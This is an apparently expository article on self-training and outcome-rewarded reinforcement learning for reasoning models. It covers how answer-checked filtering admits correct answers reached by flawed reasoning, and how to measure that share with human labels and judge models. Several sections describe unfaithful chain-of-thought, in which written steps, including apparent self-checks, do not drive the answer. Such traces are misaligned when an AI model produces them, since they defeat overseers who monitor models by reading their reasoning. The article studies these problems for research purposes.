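# Correct answers from flawed reasoning in self-training filtered by final answers

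## How self-training on answer-checked solutions works

Self-training is a way to improve a language model by training it on text it wrote itself. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem. Developers collect many such solutions, keep the better ones and train the model further on those, which makes similar solutions more probable. For mathematics, multiple-choice questions and much of programming, the easiest way to identify the better solutions is to check the end result, either by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running the code against tests.

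Self-training on answer-checked solutions is attractive mostly because it is cheap. Many problems have known answers, but people are slow and expensive at writing out the reasoning that leads to them. A model that reasons before it answers supplies that reasoning as a *trace*, the written working that comes before the final answer. An *outcome filter* keeps a solution if its final answer passes the check, whatever the trace contains. This turns a list of problems and answers into a training set of worked solutions without anyone having to read them. However, a solution with a correct final answer enters the training set even if its trace contains a wrong step that a later mistake cancels, or no real argument at all.

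### The loop

The developers start with a pretrained model and a set of problems with reference answers. They usually also put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format. One cycle, or *round*, goes as follows.

1. The model writes one or more complete solutions to each problem, each with a trace and a final answer.
2. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the reference and discards the solutions that do not match.
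3. The developers fine-tune the model on the survivors: they adjust its weights so that, given the problem, it assigns a higher probability to each surviving solution.
4. The updated model writes new solutions and the next round begins, until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 maximises the sum, over all sampled solutions, of r · log π(trace, answer | problem), where π is the model's probability and r is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. Only the answer determines r, but when r is 1, the update also raises the probability of every token in the trace, including those in a bad step.

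Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of the loop in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and generated one trace per problem by choosing the most probable token at each step. They restarted fine-tuning from the original pretrained model in every round to limit overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the loop reached 68.8% accuracy with traces for only 69.7% of the training questions, while the same model trained to give the answer directly reached 60.0%. These results leave out a further step in which the model sees the correct answer to problems it failed. The researchers assumed that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones, which is a weaker claim than saying that the surviving traces are good.

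Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, applies the same idea with many samples per question and a single round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew up to 100 solutions per question on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or arithmetic that failed a Python check, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this left about 5 distinct solutions out of about 53 correct ones per question, and training on them raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to the low diversity of its solutions, fewer than three distinct ones per question.

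In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) combined many samples with several rounds in a method they called ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. Here the hidden quantity is a good solution. The researchers drew 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and kept at most 10 so that easy problems would not dominate the data. Three rounds brought Google's PaLM 2-L to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%.

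*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) treats STaR and RFT as synonyms, and the main design choice it records is whether each round restarts from the base model or continues from the last one. It also notes that the training of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 included a stage of this kind. More recently, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports large gains over the baseline from RFT on a model's own correct-answer traces, but accuracy on easy and medium problems was 60.1% with one random seed and 55.7% with another.

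### The online relative

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on each batch of its solutions as soon as a checker has scored them, and the updated model generates the next batch. When the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, this is outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, which papers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as the standard way to train models to produce long reasoning traces, and names Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as its dominant algorithm.

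GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict how much reward to expect, and credits each solution with the difference between its actual and its expected reward. GRPO drops the second network. It draws a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 in the original work, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The credit, or *advantage*, of solution i is

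A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R over the group) / (standard deviation of R over the group),

and in the outcome-only version every token of the solution receives the same advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the rule with the reward now common, R = 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. (The original work took R from a trained reward model, which had itself learned from answer-correctness labels.)

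If two of the group's eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are correct, or none, every solution's reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely about a solution's value relative to its peers. This matters for flawed traces because a lone correct answer among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9, so the push on a single solution is strongest on the problems the model almost never solves.

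RFT gives correct solutions a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, whereas GRPO makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, by amounts that depend on the success rate. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO did better than an online version of RFT on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and attributes the improvement to the weighting. However, the two methods also used different rewards in that comparison, since the GRPO runs used the trained reward model and the online RFT runs used a plain answer check. Under either method, a plain answer check cannot distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer by luck.

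### Two errors with one name

Much of the literature, including Singh and colleagues and Koh and colleagues, uses "false positive" for a lucky solution, meaning one with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it for cases where a verifier passes something it should have failed.

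A *false acceptance* occurs when a checker passes a wrong answer. For example, if the correct answer is 12, a checker that searches the last line for the string "12" will also pass "112", which a stricter comparison would prevent. A *flawed-but-correct solution* has a correct final answer but an invalid or missing derivation, such as a trace that misreads the problem, divides where it should multiply, and still reaches the correct answer. Better answer comparison can't catch such solutions, because the checker is already working correctly. The *flawed share* is the fraction of correct-answer solutions that are flawed in this way.

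### How much one filter lets through

Three probabilities determine what share of the accepted traces are flawed after one round of filtering. Wen and colleagues introduced them to analyse GRPO, but they apply to any outcome filter. Let p be the chance that a sampled trace is sound, meaning logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in an accepted answer, and β the chance that a flawed trace does. A sound trace can still fail, for instance by miscopying its result into the last line, so α is a little below 1.

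Out of N samples, pN have sound traces, and αpN of those pass. The other (1 − p)N are flawed, and β(1 − p)N of those pass. Dividing the flawed survivors by all survivors gives

flawed share = (1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β).

This is Bayes' rule, and it holds exactly when the checker makes no errors. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, β includes those false acceptances, and some of the "flawed" traces that pass the check have wrong answers too. Wen and colleagues measure the fraction of correct traces among correct answers, so their figure is one minus the flawed share.

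The table works three cases for 10,000 samples each. The values of p, α and β are illustrations, not measurements.

| Problem | p | α | β | Sound survivors | Flawed survivors | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, open answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5,700 | 400 | 6.6% |
| Hard, open answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Five answer options | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2,850 | 1,400 | 33% |

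On the hard problem, β is half its value on the moderate problem, so a flawed trace is half as likely to pass the filter. But flawed traces outnumber sound ones by 19 to 1 before filtering, and a sound trace is 19 times as likely to pass, so half of the remaining traces are flawed. In general, the filter multiplies the odds that a trace is flawed by β/α. When the model rarely reasons well about a problem, even a filter that stops 95% of flawed traces can leave a training set that is half flawed. The value of α matters much less. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 on the moderate problem raises the flawed share only from 6.6% to 7.7%.

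The third case depends on β, which is higher when the answer is easier to guess. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a guess on CommonsenseQA is right about 20% of the time whatever the reasoning, and that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30%. With β at 0.30, the share in the third row rises from 33% to 42%. With two options and β at 0.5, it would be 55%. In their addition task, by contrast, a faulty trace almost always ended in a wrong sum. They list tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, as a limitation of their method because these yield many poor traces.

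Correct free-form numerical answers can still come from flawed reasoning. *Self-Explore* (2024) claims that where the space of possible answers is large enough, a correct final answer strongly indicates that the reasoning is error-free. The formula only partly supports this. A large answer space lowers β but doesn't change p, and on a problem with p = 0.05, even a β of 0.01 leaves a flawed share of 17%. β also falls more slowly than the number of possible answers suggests, because a flawed trace rarely produces a random answer. It may be a nearly correct derivation with a gap in it, or a half-remembered result with some working attached.

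The pipeline's design also affects how much of the training set comes from hard problems. With one sample per problem, the hard problem in the table yields a solution that passes the filter 9.5% of the time. With 32 samples, it yields at least one 96% of the time, and on average half of its surviving solutions are flawed. A cap on solutions per problem, like the 10 that Singh and colleagues used, also raises the share from hard problems. Suppose a data set holds equal numbers of the moderate and the hard problem, with 32 samples for each. Without a cap, about 12% of the surviving solutions are flawed. With a cap of 10, the moderate problem loses half its solutions while the hard one keeps all of its own, and the flawed share rises to about 17%. The cap may still be worth having, since a model learns little from its twentieth solution to an easy problem, but it lowers the quality of the traces.

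Koh and colleagues measured this effect in a related design. They found that ordinary STaR sampling trained on some hard questions once or twice in ten rounds and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. They tried a sampler that favoured the hard questions, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged 100 surviving solutions from each method on each of four data sets. Favouring hard questions raised the rate of flawed-but-correct solutions by 9% on average. The size of the effect is uncertain because the judge was a model and the samples were small, but its direction matches the formula.

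The same three numbers determine the average advantages in a single GRPO update. For the hard problem in the table, with a large group, a sound trace gets an average advantage of about +2.9 and a flawed trace about −0.15, because most flawed traces fail. The update therefore favours sound reasoning on average, and Wen and colleagues prove that this holds whenever α exceeds β. Whether this is enough to eliminate flawed traces over many rounds depends on how p, α and β shift as the model changes. Within a single update, a flawed trace that reaches the right answer gets +3.1, the same as a sound trace that does. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that α may not exceed β everywhere, because biases from pretraining can produce the right answer by a spurious route, and training may then reinforce the flawed traces.

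## What counts as flawed reasoning behind a correct answer

Measuring the share of flawed traces requires deciding which traces are sound, and published studies use different criteria. Suppose three solutions reach the same correct answer. One divides by x without checking that x is not zero, another infers a rule from three cases, and the last gives the answer after a page of unrelated algebra. A team that counts all three as flawed will report a much higher share than a team that counts only the last, even with the same data.

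### Six ways a bad derivation reaches the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The solutions came from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning. They sampled four solutions to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed the solutions and drafted a list of error types. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then checked each solution, assigned an error type to the flawed ones, and wrote an explanation where no type fitted.

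| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0; the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3 and declares it always even |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there |
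| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral; the largest-area case, which the problem asks for, is equilateral |
| Outcome-irrelevant errors | 15 | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

One solution can contain several of these flaws, so a labelling sheet needs to allow more than one type per solution. Asked for all pairs of functions f and g satisfying an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed and then wrote down the correct one, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no derivation (a miracle step). It checked the pair only at n = 1 and accepted it for every n (inductive overgeneralization). While arguing that no other pair works, it computed f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, which did not change the answer (an outcome-irrelevant error).

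Numerical coincidences can be hard to spot. Another problem repeats a three-step move six times: reflect a point in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid one step each time it should have undone the whole move, so it went back two moves instead of six. It still got the right answer, because making the move twice returns any point to its starting position. Every reflection and shift in the trace is correct, so a checker that only recomputes the arithmetic would pass it.

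A different solution to the same problem proved that two moves cancel and reached the right conclusion, but an unnecessary check at the end gave (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Under a strict reading this solution is also flawed, but few people would want to discard it for the same reason as the other one.

### Which errors are too small to count

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, gave their annotators four criteria. A solution with a correct answer counts as flawed if it contains any of these:

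- **A jump in reasoning.** The trace omits essential steps, as when Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem with no intermediate calculations.
- **A logical error.** The trace misapplies a theorem, contradicts itself or assumes something without justification, as when a model set f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1 and gave no reason.
- **A calculation error.** One model evaluated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847.
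- **A conceptual error.** The trace misunderstands a theorem, a definition or the problem, as when a model misread the notation n$, which stands for a tower of exponents built from n!.

These criteria describe what is wrong with a step, while the six types mostly describe how the answer came out correct despite the error. The two schemes therefore don't map neatly onto each other. Wang and colleagues count both inferring a rule from three cases and assuming that a triangle is equilateral as logical errors, but Mang and colleagues put them in separate types. A miracle step resembles a jump in reasoning, but the working before it usually leads to a different answer. One of Mang and colleagues' examples gets x = −827 from a wrong equation, then gives the correct x = 73 on the next line.

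The schemes also differ in strictness. Wang and colleagues let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer, whereas Mang and colleagues record outcome-irrelevant errors as one of their error types. Disregarding such errors is sensible, but the rule is vague, because in a set of solutions that all end correctly, no error prevented a correct answer. A more usable test is to correct the slips, keep the method, and see what answer results. With x = 5 in place of −5, the absolute value is still 5, so the method was sound. The digit-cancelling solution has no slip to correct, since the method itself is the error. The wrong equation gives −827 even when solved without slips, so that method was also unsound.

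In Mang and colleagues' sample, 49 of the 131 recorded flaws are neglected preconditions or outcome-irrelevant errors, so a team that excused both would count 37% fewer flaws in the same solutions. Some of the neglected preconditions are barely errors. For example, if an equation already contains log x, then x must be positive, and a trace that uses this fact without stating it has only left out a remark.

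When a model corrects itself, the label should apply to the derivation that remains after the corrections. Mang and colleagues instructed their automatic judge not to count errors that the model itself notices and fixes. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), whose taxonomy of defects came from a language model reading the traces of three others, does list a self-corrected error as a defect, but keeps it separate from a final answer disconnected from its derivation. This distinction is easy to lose when each step is labeled separately. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) label each step as correct and useful, correct but without progress, or wrong, and score a solution's validity by its worst step. Applied literally to a long trace, this rule would mark as invalid any solution in which the model makes a mistake and repairs it. Their middle category is still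 useful, because restating the problem adds unnecessary words but doesn't make a solution flawed.

### Invalid, incomplete and unfaithful

An *invalid* trace contains a false or unjustified step on which its conclusion depends. An *incomplete* trace leaves out steps that the conclusion needs, though every step it states may be true. An *unfaithful* trace misrepresents how the model got its answer, and it may be both valid and complete. A careful reader can identify invalid and incomplete traces, but reading may not reveal unfaithfulness because it concerns the computation behind the text. A solution with a correct answer counts as flawed-but-correct only if its trace is invalid or incomplete.

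Papers don't always keep to this. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, covers both "post-hoc reasoning", which justifies an answer the model had already reached, and "spurious reasoning chains", which look coherent but lack a real connection to the question or the answer. Many spurious chains would be invalid or incomplete by the definitions above, so a published rate of unfaithful reasoning can include solutions that other researchers call false positives.

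Whether a solution is incomplete depends on how much the reader can fill in. Mang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote such terse solutions that annotators had trouble assessing them, and they suspected this raised the share of its solutions judged flawed. A reasonable rule is that a gap counts as a flaw if filling it requires the idea that makes the problem hard. Under this rule, a solution can skip expanding a bracket, but it can't skip proving that a sequence repeats if the whole solution depends on that.

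A trace can also be both invalid and unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes traces with an error, such as a miscalculated hypotenuse, that the model later fixes without mentioning it. The written steps do not lead to the model's answer, so the trace is invalid. Some unwritten computation must have produced the answer, so the trace is also unfaithful.

### Why an unfaithful trace can pass every step check

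Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, illustrate the difficulty with tiny transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. A typical line is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the middle expression is the reasoning step and −1 wraps round to 96. One model could compute 96 from "18 − 19", while another could compute it directly from "2 × 9 − 19" and ignore the middle expression. Both would write the same correct line, so a checker that verifies each arrow would pass both.

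Distinguishing them requires changing the step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If someone replaces 18 with 30, a model that uses the written step answers 11, and a model that ignores it still answers 96. A step verifier only compares each line with the lines before it and with the problem, and an unfaithful trace can pass both checks.

Larger models often ignore a changed step when the problem is easy. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, cut the trace there and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of continuations. They classed 94.5% as silent bypass, meaning the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the error led to a wrong answer in 40.9%. The kind of edit explains little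 of this gap, since altering a number in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The split between silent bypass and open correction is much less reliable than the wrong-answer rates, because it changed greatly with the instructions given to the labelling model.

Each silent bypass is itself a flawed solution with a correct answer, because it contains a wrong step. However, the experiment shows only that the model can reach the answer without the original step. The model may still use that step when it is left unaltered.

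In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) examined the model's computation more directly. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of lookups among invented names, so that it could not know the answers from pretraining. They then replaced its internal activations at a written step with activations from a run in which that step named something else. The final answer changed to the one the new step implied in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text. Most written steps in this task affected the answer, but editing the text exaggerated how much. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure for replaced activations fell from 68.4% for chains of two lookups to 29.7% for chains of six.

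In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its internal activations partway through the trace. On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the classifiers could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the trace, well before a reader could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the classifiers and the reader both started near chance and improved together. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates that about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no causal effect on the answer. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some a model appeared to verify its own work. A check written in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model checked anything.

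Apart from the result for the smaller Qwen model, these experiments suggest that valid but unfaithful traces are most common on problems the model finds easy. Invalid and incomplete traces should be most common on problems it finds hard, because p is low there. A filter that checks steps is therefore mainly useful on hard problems, and can do very little about unfaithfulness on easy ones.

### Where a miracle answer comes from

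When a solution reaches the right answer through a miracle step, the answer can't have come from the written derivation. To find where it came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning. They listed 64 candidate answers per problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs as it generates. The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It contained the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other types of flaw.

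They take this as evidence of memorization, meaning that the model saw the question with its answer in pretraining and can recall the answer but not a derivation. Their argument depends on ruling out other explanations, of which blind guessing is an easy one. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Many OlympiadBench answers are expressions or functions, which are also hard to guess at random.

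Their argument against easy problems is weaker. They point out that the model solves fewer than 20% of competition-level problems in a single attempt, even with reasoning. But an average over all problems is weak evidence about the ones the model answered correctly, the only ones that could have flawed-but-correct solutions. Their sample also included questions from MATH and AMC, which are easier than AIME.

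Informed guessing is even harder to rule out, and the candidate answers that Mang and colleagues print suggest it. For an AIME problem with the answer 468, 12 of the 13 printed candidates are multiples of 13. For one with the answer 809, the candidates include 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, the year of the contest. Several candidates are above 999, the largest possible AIME answer. This looks more like combining numbers from the problem in plausible ways than like recalling a stored answer. Mang and colleagues reply that informed guessing should do much worse on OlympiadBench, where possible answers vary far more, and that recall there was comparable. This argument has some force, but the range of 33% to 73% across benchmarks is consistent with both explanations.

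The gap between 83% and 63% does not settle whether memorization is the main cause either. If the probe used the 21 hand-labelled miracle steps, 20 points is only about two standard errors. Some gap is also expected whatever the source of the answers, because a solution gets the label when its answer came from somewhere other than the derivation. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation. A better test would be to run the probe on problems written after the model's training data ended, or on old problems with changed numbers. If the model still listed the correct answers as often, memorization could not be the main cause.

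Someone running a pipeline can use the probe without knowing what causes its results. A model that can produce the answer without reasoning can also produce it after bad reasoning, which raises β. One can run the probe on the training problems and treat a correct answer as weak evidence of sound reasoning wherever the model also finds it without reasoning. Checking 64 candidates would flag up to 73% of problems, which is too many for this purpose. Checking only the top one or two would pick out the worst cases.

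### Which flaws to remove, count or tolerate

How to treat a flawed solution depends on whether its method would give a wrong answer on a slightly different problem, and on whether anyone will use the model's written reasoning. In the table, "remove" means dropping the solution from the training set, "count" means keeping it but tracking how common its type is in each round, and "tolerate" means treating it as sound.

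| Flaw | Only answers matter | People use the working |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | Remove | Remove |
| Numerical coincidence | Remove | Remove |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Count | Remove |
| Unverified assumption | Count | Remove |
| Neglected precondition | Count | Remove, unless the problem guarantees the condition |
| Gap that hides the hard idea | Count | Remove |
| Outcome-irrelevant error | Tolerate | Count |
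| Error the model corrects itself | Tolerate | Tolerate |

None of these studies trained models on each type separately, so the table is based on how well each method carries over to new problems, not on measured damage. Cancelling digits fails on almost every other fraction, and a miracle step teaches the model to abandon its derivation. Generalizing from small cases often works on contest problems, so a team that only wants correct answers might keep solutions that do it. But the method fails without warning. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but equals 41² at n = 40. If the number of these solutions rises over several rounds, the team should start removing them.

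Outcome-irrelevant errors should be tolerated, partly because careful solutions contain more places where a mistake can occur. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 while outcome-irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. In data for training a step verifier, however, every wrong step, even a harmless one, needs a label, or the verifier learns to accept it.

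A team that plans to monitor the model by reading its traces also needs to count unfaithful ones. Checking whether the steps are correct won't identify these, so the team has to edit steps in a sample of traces and measure how often the answer changes accordingly.

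## Measuring how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

Once a team has decided which errors count, it can estimate the flawed share of its own training set. People can carefully read a few hundred solutions but not a few hundred thousand, so a team will usually want a language model to judge the rest. The judge also makes mistakes, and its uncorrected count can be off by a factor of two. An audit therefore involves labeling a sample of correct-answer solutions by hand, measuring the judge's errors against those labels, and correcting the judge's count.

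### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the solutions that will enter training, after the answer check, the removal of duplicates and any cap on solutions per problem. These steps change the mix of easy and hard problems, and therefore the share of solutions with flawed reasoning. Because that share varies with difficulty, the team should divide the pool by difficulty and sample each part separately. A self-training pipeline can already measure difficulty well by the share of the model's attempts at a problem that reached the correct answer.

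Suppose a pool holds 10,000 solutions and the team can afford to label 200 of them. The counts below are invented.

| Attempts with a correct answer | Solutions in pool | Labelled | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 6,000 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 10% to 50% | 3,000 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Under 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 24 | 40% |

Dividing all 37 flawed solutions by 200 gives 18.5%, which overestimates the rate in the full pool because the team oversampled hard problems. Weighting each group's flaw rate by its share of the pool gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 11.5%. Hard problems make up a tenth of the pool but account for about a third of its flawed solutions. A plain random sample of 200 would have included only about 20 hard problems, too few to say much about where the flaws are.

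Labeling one solution per problem is also better, because solutions to the same problem tend to share a method, and with it a flaw. If a team labels four solutions to each of 50 problems, and labels within a problem have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as it would be with independent labels. The 200 labels then give about the same precision as 80 independent ones.

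### Labelling by hand

Labellers should recheck the final answer before they read the trace, so that false acceptances are counted separately. They also shouldn't know which model or round a solution came from. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) used a rule in *CHAMP* that works well for reading the trace. They took 270 competition problems, generated two solutions to each with one of four models, and marked the first wrong step in every solution that had one. They counted only objective mistakes, such as an arithmetic error or a misread question, and not strategies that looked unpromising. Marking a specific step gives labellers something definite to discuss when they disagree. Using this rule, Mao and colleagues found that models often reached the correct answer through wrong steps.

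Annotators will be unable to judge some solutions. Mang and colleagues discarded five of their 170 questions, one because it depended on a diagram and four because the annotators could not follow the mathematics or were unsure what the solution meant. Discarding such questions probably lowers the measured share of flawed solutions, since problems that are hard for people to judge are often hard for the model too. A simple remedy is to report the share twice, counting every discard first as sound and then as flawed. With 30 flawed solutions and 6 discards among 200, the two figures are 15% and 18%.

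The sample size sets the margin of error. If x of n independently drawn solutions are flawed and p = x/n, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If 30 of 200 solutions are flawed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Halving its width takes four times as many labels. Comparing two rounds takes even more. A team needs about 900 labels in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flawed share from 15% to 20%. Most teams can't label that many solutions every round, which is the main argument for using a judge model.

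### Correcting a judge's count

A judge model makes two kinds of error: it misses flawed solutions, and it flags sound ones. Let s be the fraction of flawed solutions that it catches, c the fraction of sound solutions that it clears, and q the true flawed share. The judge then flags a share

f = s·q + (1 − c)(1 − q),

and solving for q gives

q = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 22% of the pool, catches 60% of flawed solutions and clears 90% of sound ones. The corrected share of flawed solutions is (0.22 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.50 = 24%. In a pool of 1,000 solutions, 240 would then be flawed. The judge would catch 144 of them and wrongly flag 76 of the 760 sound ones, for 220 flags in total. The raw 22% is close to the corrected 24% because the 96 misses and the 76 false alarms almost cancel. If only 5% of solutions were flawed, the same judge would flag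 12.5%, and most of its flags would be false alarms.

The correction depends on the estimates of s and c, and the estimate of s is the less reliable of the two because the hand-labelled sample contains few flawed solutions. If the 60% means the judge caught 18 of 30 flawed solutions, the 95% interval for s runs from 42% to 75%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 18% to 37%, even if c and f were known exactly. When s + c is close to 1, the judge is hardly better than chance and the formula gives erratic results, including negative ones.

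If the hand-labelled solutions are a random sample of the same pool, a team does not need s and c. Suppose the judge flags 44 of 200 labelled solutions, of which 29 are flawed, and clears 156, of which 19 are flawed. The estimated share of flawed solutions is then 0.22 × 29/44 + 0.78 × 19/156 = 24%, where 0.22 and 0.78 are the fractions of the whole pool that the judge flags and clears. This estimate is only slightly more precise than one from the hand labels alone. The variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, here 0.27, so judging the entire pool improves precision about as much as 70 extra hand labels would.

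The second method fails when a team reuses old labels on a new pool, for example in a later round, because the chance that a flagged solution is really flawed depends on how common flaws are, which is what the team is trying to measure. The values of s and c should change less, though they aren't guaranteed to stay fixed.

### A real judge tested against people

Mang and colleagues published enough detail on their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to try both methods. People and the judge each labelled the same 859 solutions, all with correct answers. The solutions came from two versions of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained, one with a reward for answers and one with a reward for reasoning.

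| Benchmark | Solutions | Flawed, according to people | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |
| All | 859 | 304 (35%) | 388 (45%) |

Overall, the judge flagged 97% of the flawed solutions and accepted 83% of the sound ones. It was therefore too strict, which inflated its estimates of the share of flawed solutions most where flaws were rare. On MATH, it flagged twice as large a share of solutions as people did.

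Suppose the team had hand labels only for the other three benchmarks and wanted to correct the judge's 30% on MATH. Using the values from those three benchmarks (s = 96.5%, c = 84.8%), the formula gives 18%. The second method, which reuses the chance that a flagged or cleared solution is flawed, gives 28%. The hand-labeled rate on MATH was 14%, so the formula removed most of the judge's error and the second method removed almost none.

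### How badly models detect flaws

Most papers report a judge's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of flaws caught (recall). For finding flawed solutions,

F1 = 2 × flaws caught / (solutions flagged + solutions flawed).

Mang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound solutions as the positive class. With flawed solutions as the positive class, the same data give 2 × 295 / (388 + 304) = 0.85. F1 also changes with the share of flawed solutions, even when the judge doesn't change. A judge that catches 60% of flawed solutions (s = 0.6) and clears 90% of sound ones (c = 0.9) scores 0.71 when half the solutions are flawed and 0.34 when 5% are. A published F1 therefore can't replace s and c in an audit.

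Older and smaller models are much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at detecting flawed reasoning. Xia and colleagues collected 159 MATH solutions with correct answers, 83 of which contained a wrong step. They scored judges by macro F1, the average of the F1 for flawed solutions and the F1 for sound ones. Coin-flipping scores about 0.5. GPT-3.5 scored 0.60 and GPT-4 scored 0.73. On the harder task of locating the wrong step, they scored 0.53 and 0.61. The best judge was a 34-billion-parameter verifier that Xia and colleagues had trained on human labels for individual steps. It scored 0.80 on whole solutions and 0.78 on steps.

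Mang and colleagues compared three judges small enough that a team could run them on every solution. Their own 4-billion-parameter model, which scores a solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem, reached an F1 of 0.69. Qwen3-4B, with no extra training and a list of the six error types in its prompt, reached 0.55, and a 7-billion-parameter step verifier called ReasonFlux-PRM reached 0.38. The results for the two scoring models use whichever threshold worked best for each. A solution with a perfect score from the rubric model still had a 17.6% chance of being flawed.

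Wang and colleagues built a larger test from 453 solutions and found that Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o were all poor at detecting flawed solutions. The test was probably harder than a random sample would be, because a reward model had picked each solution from up to 256 candidates. The flawed solutions in the test were therefore ones that the reward model had rated highly.

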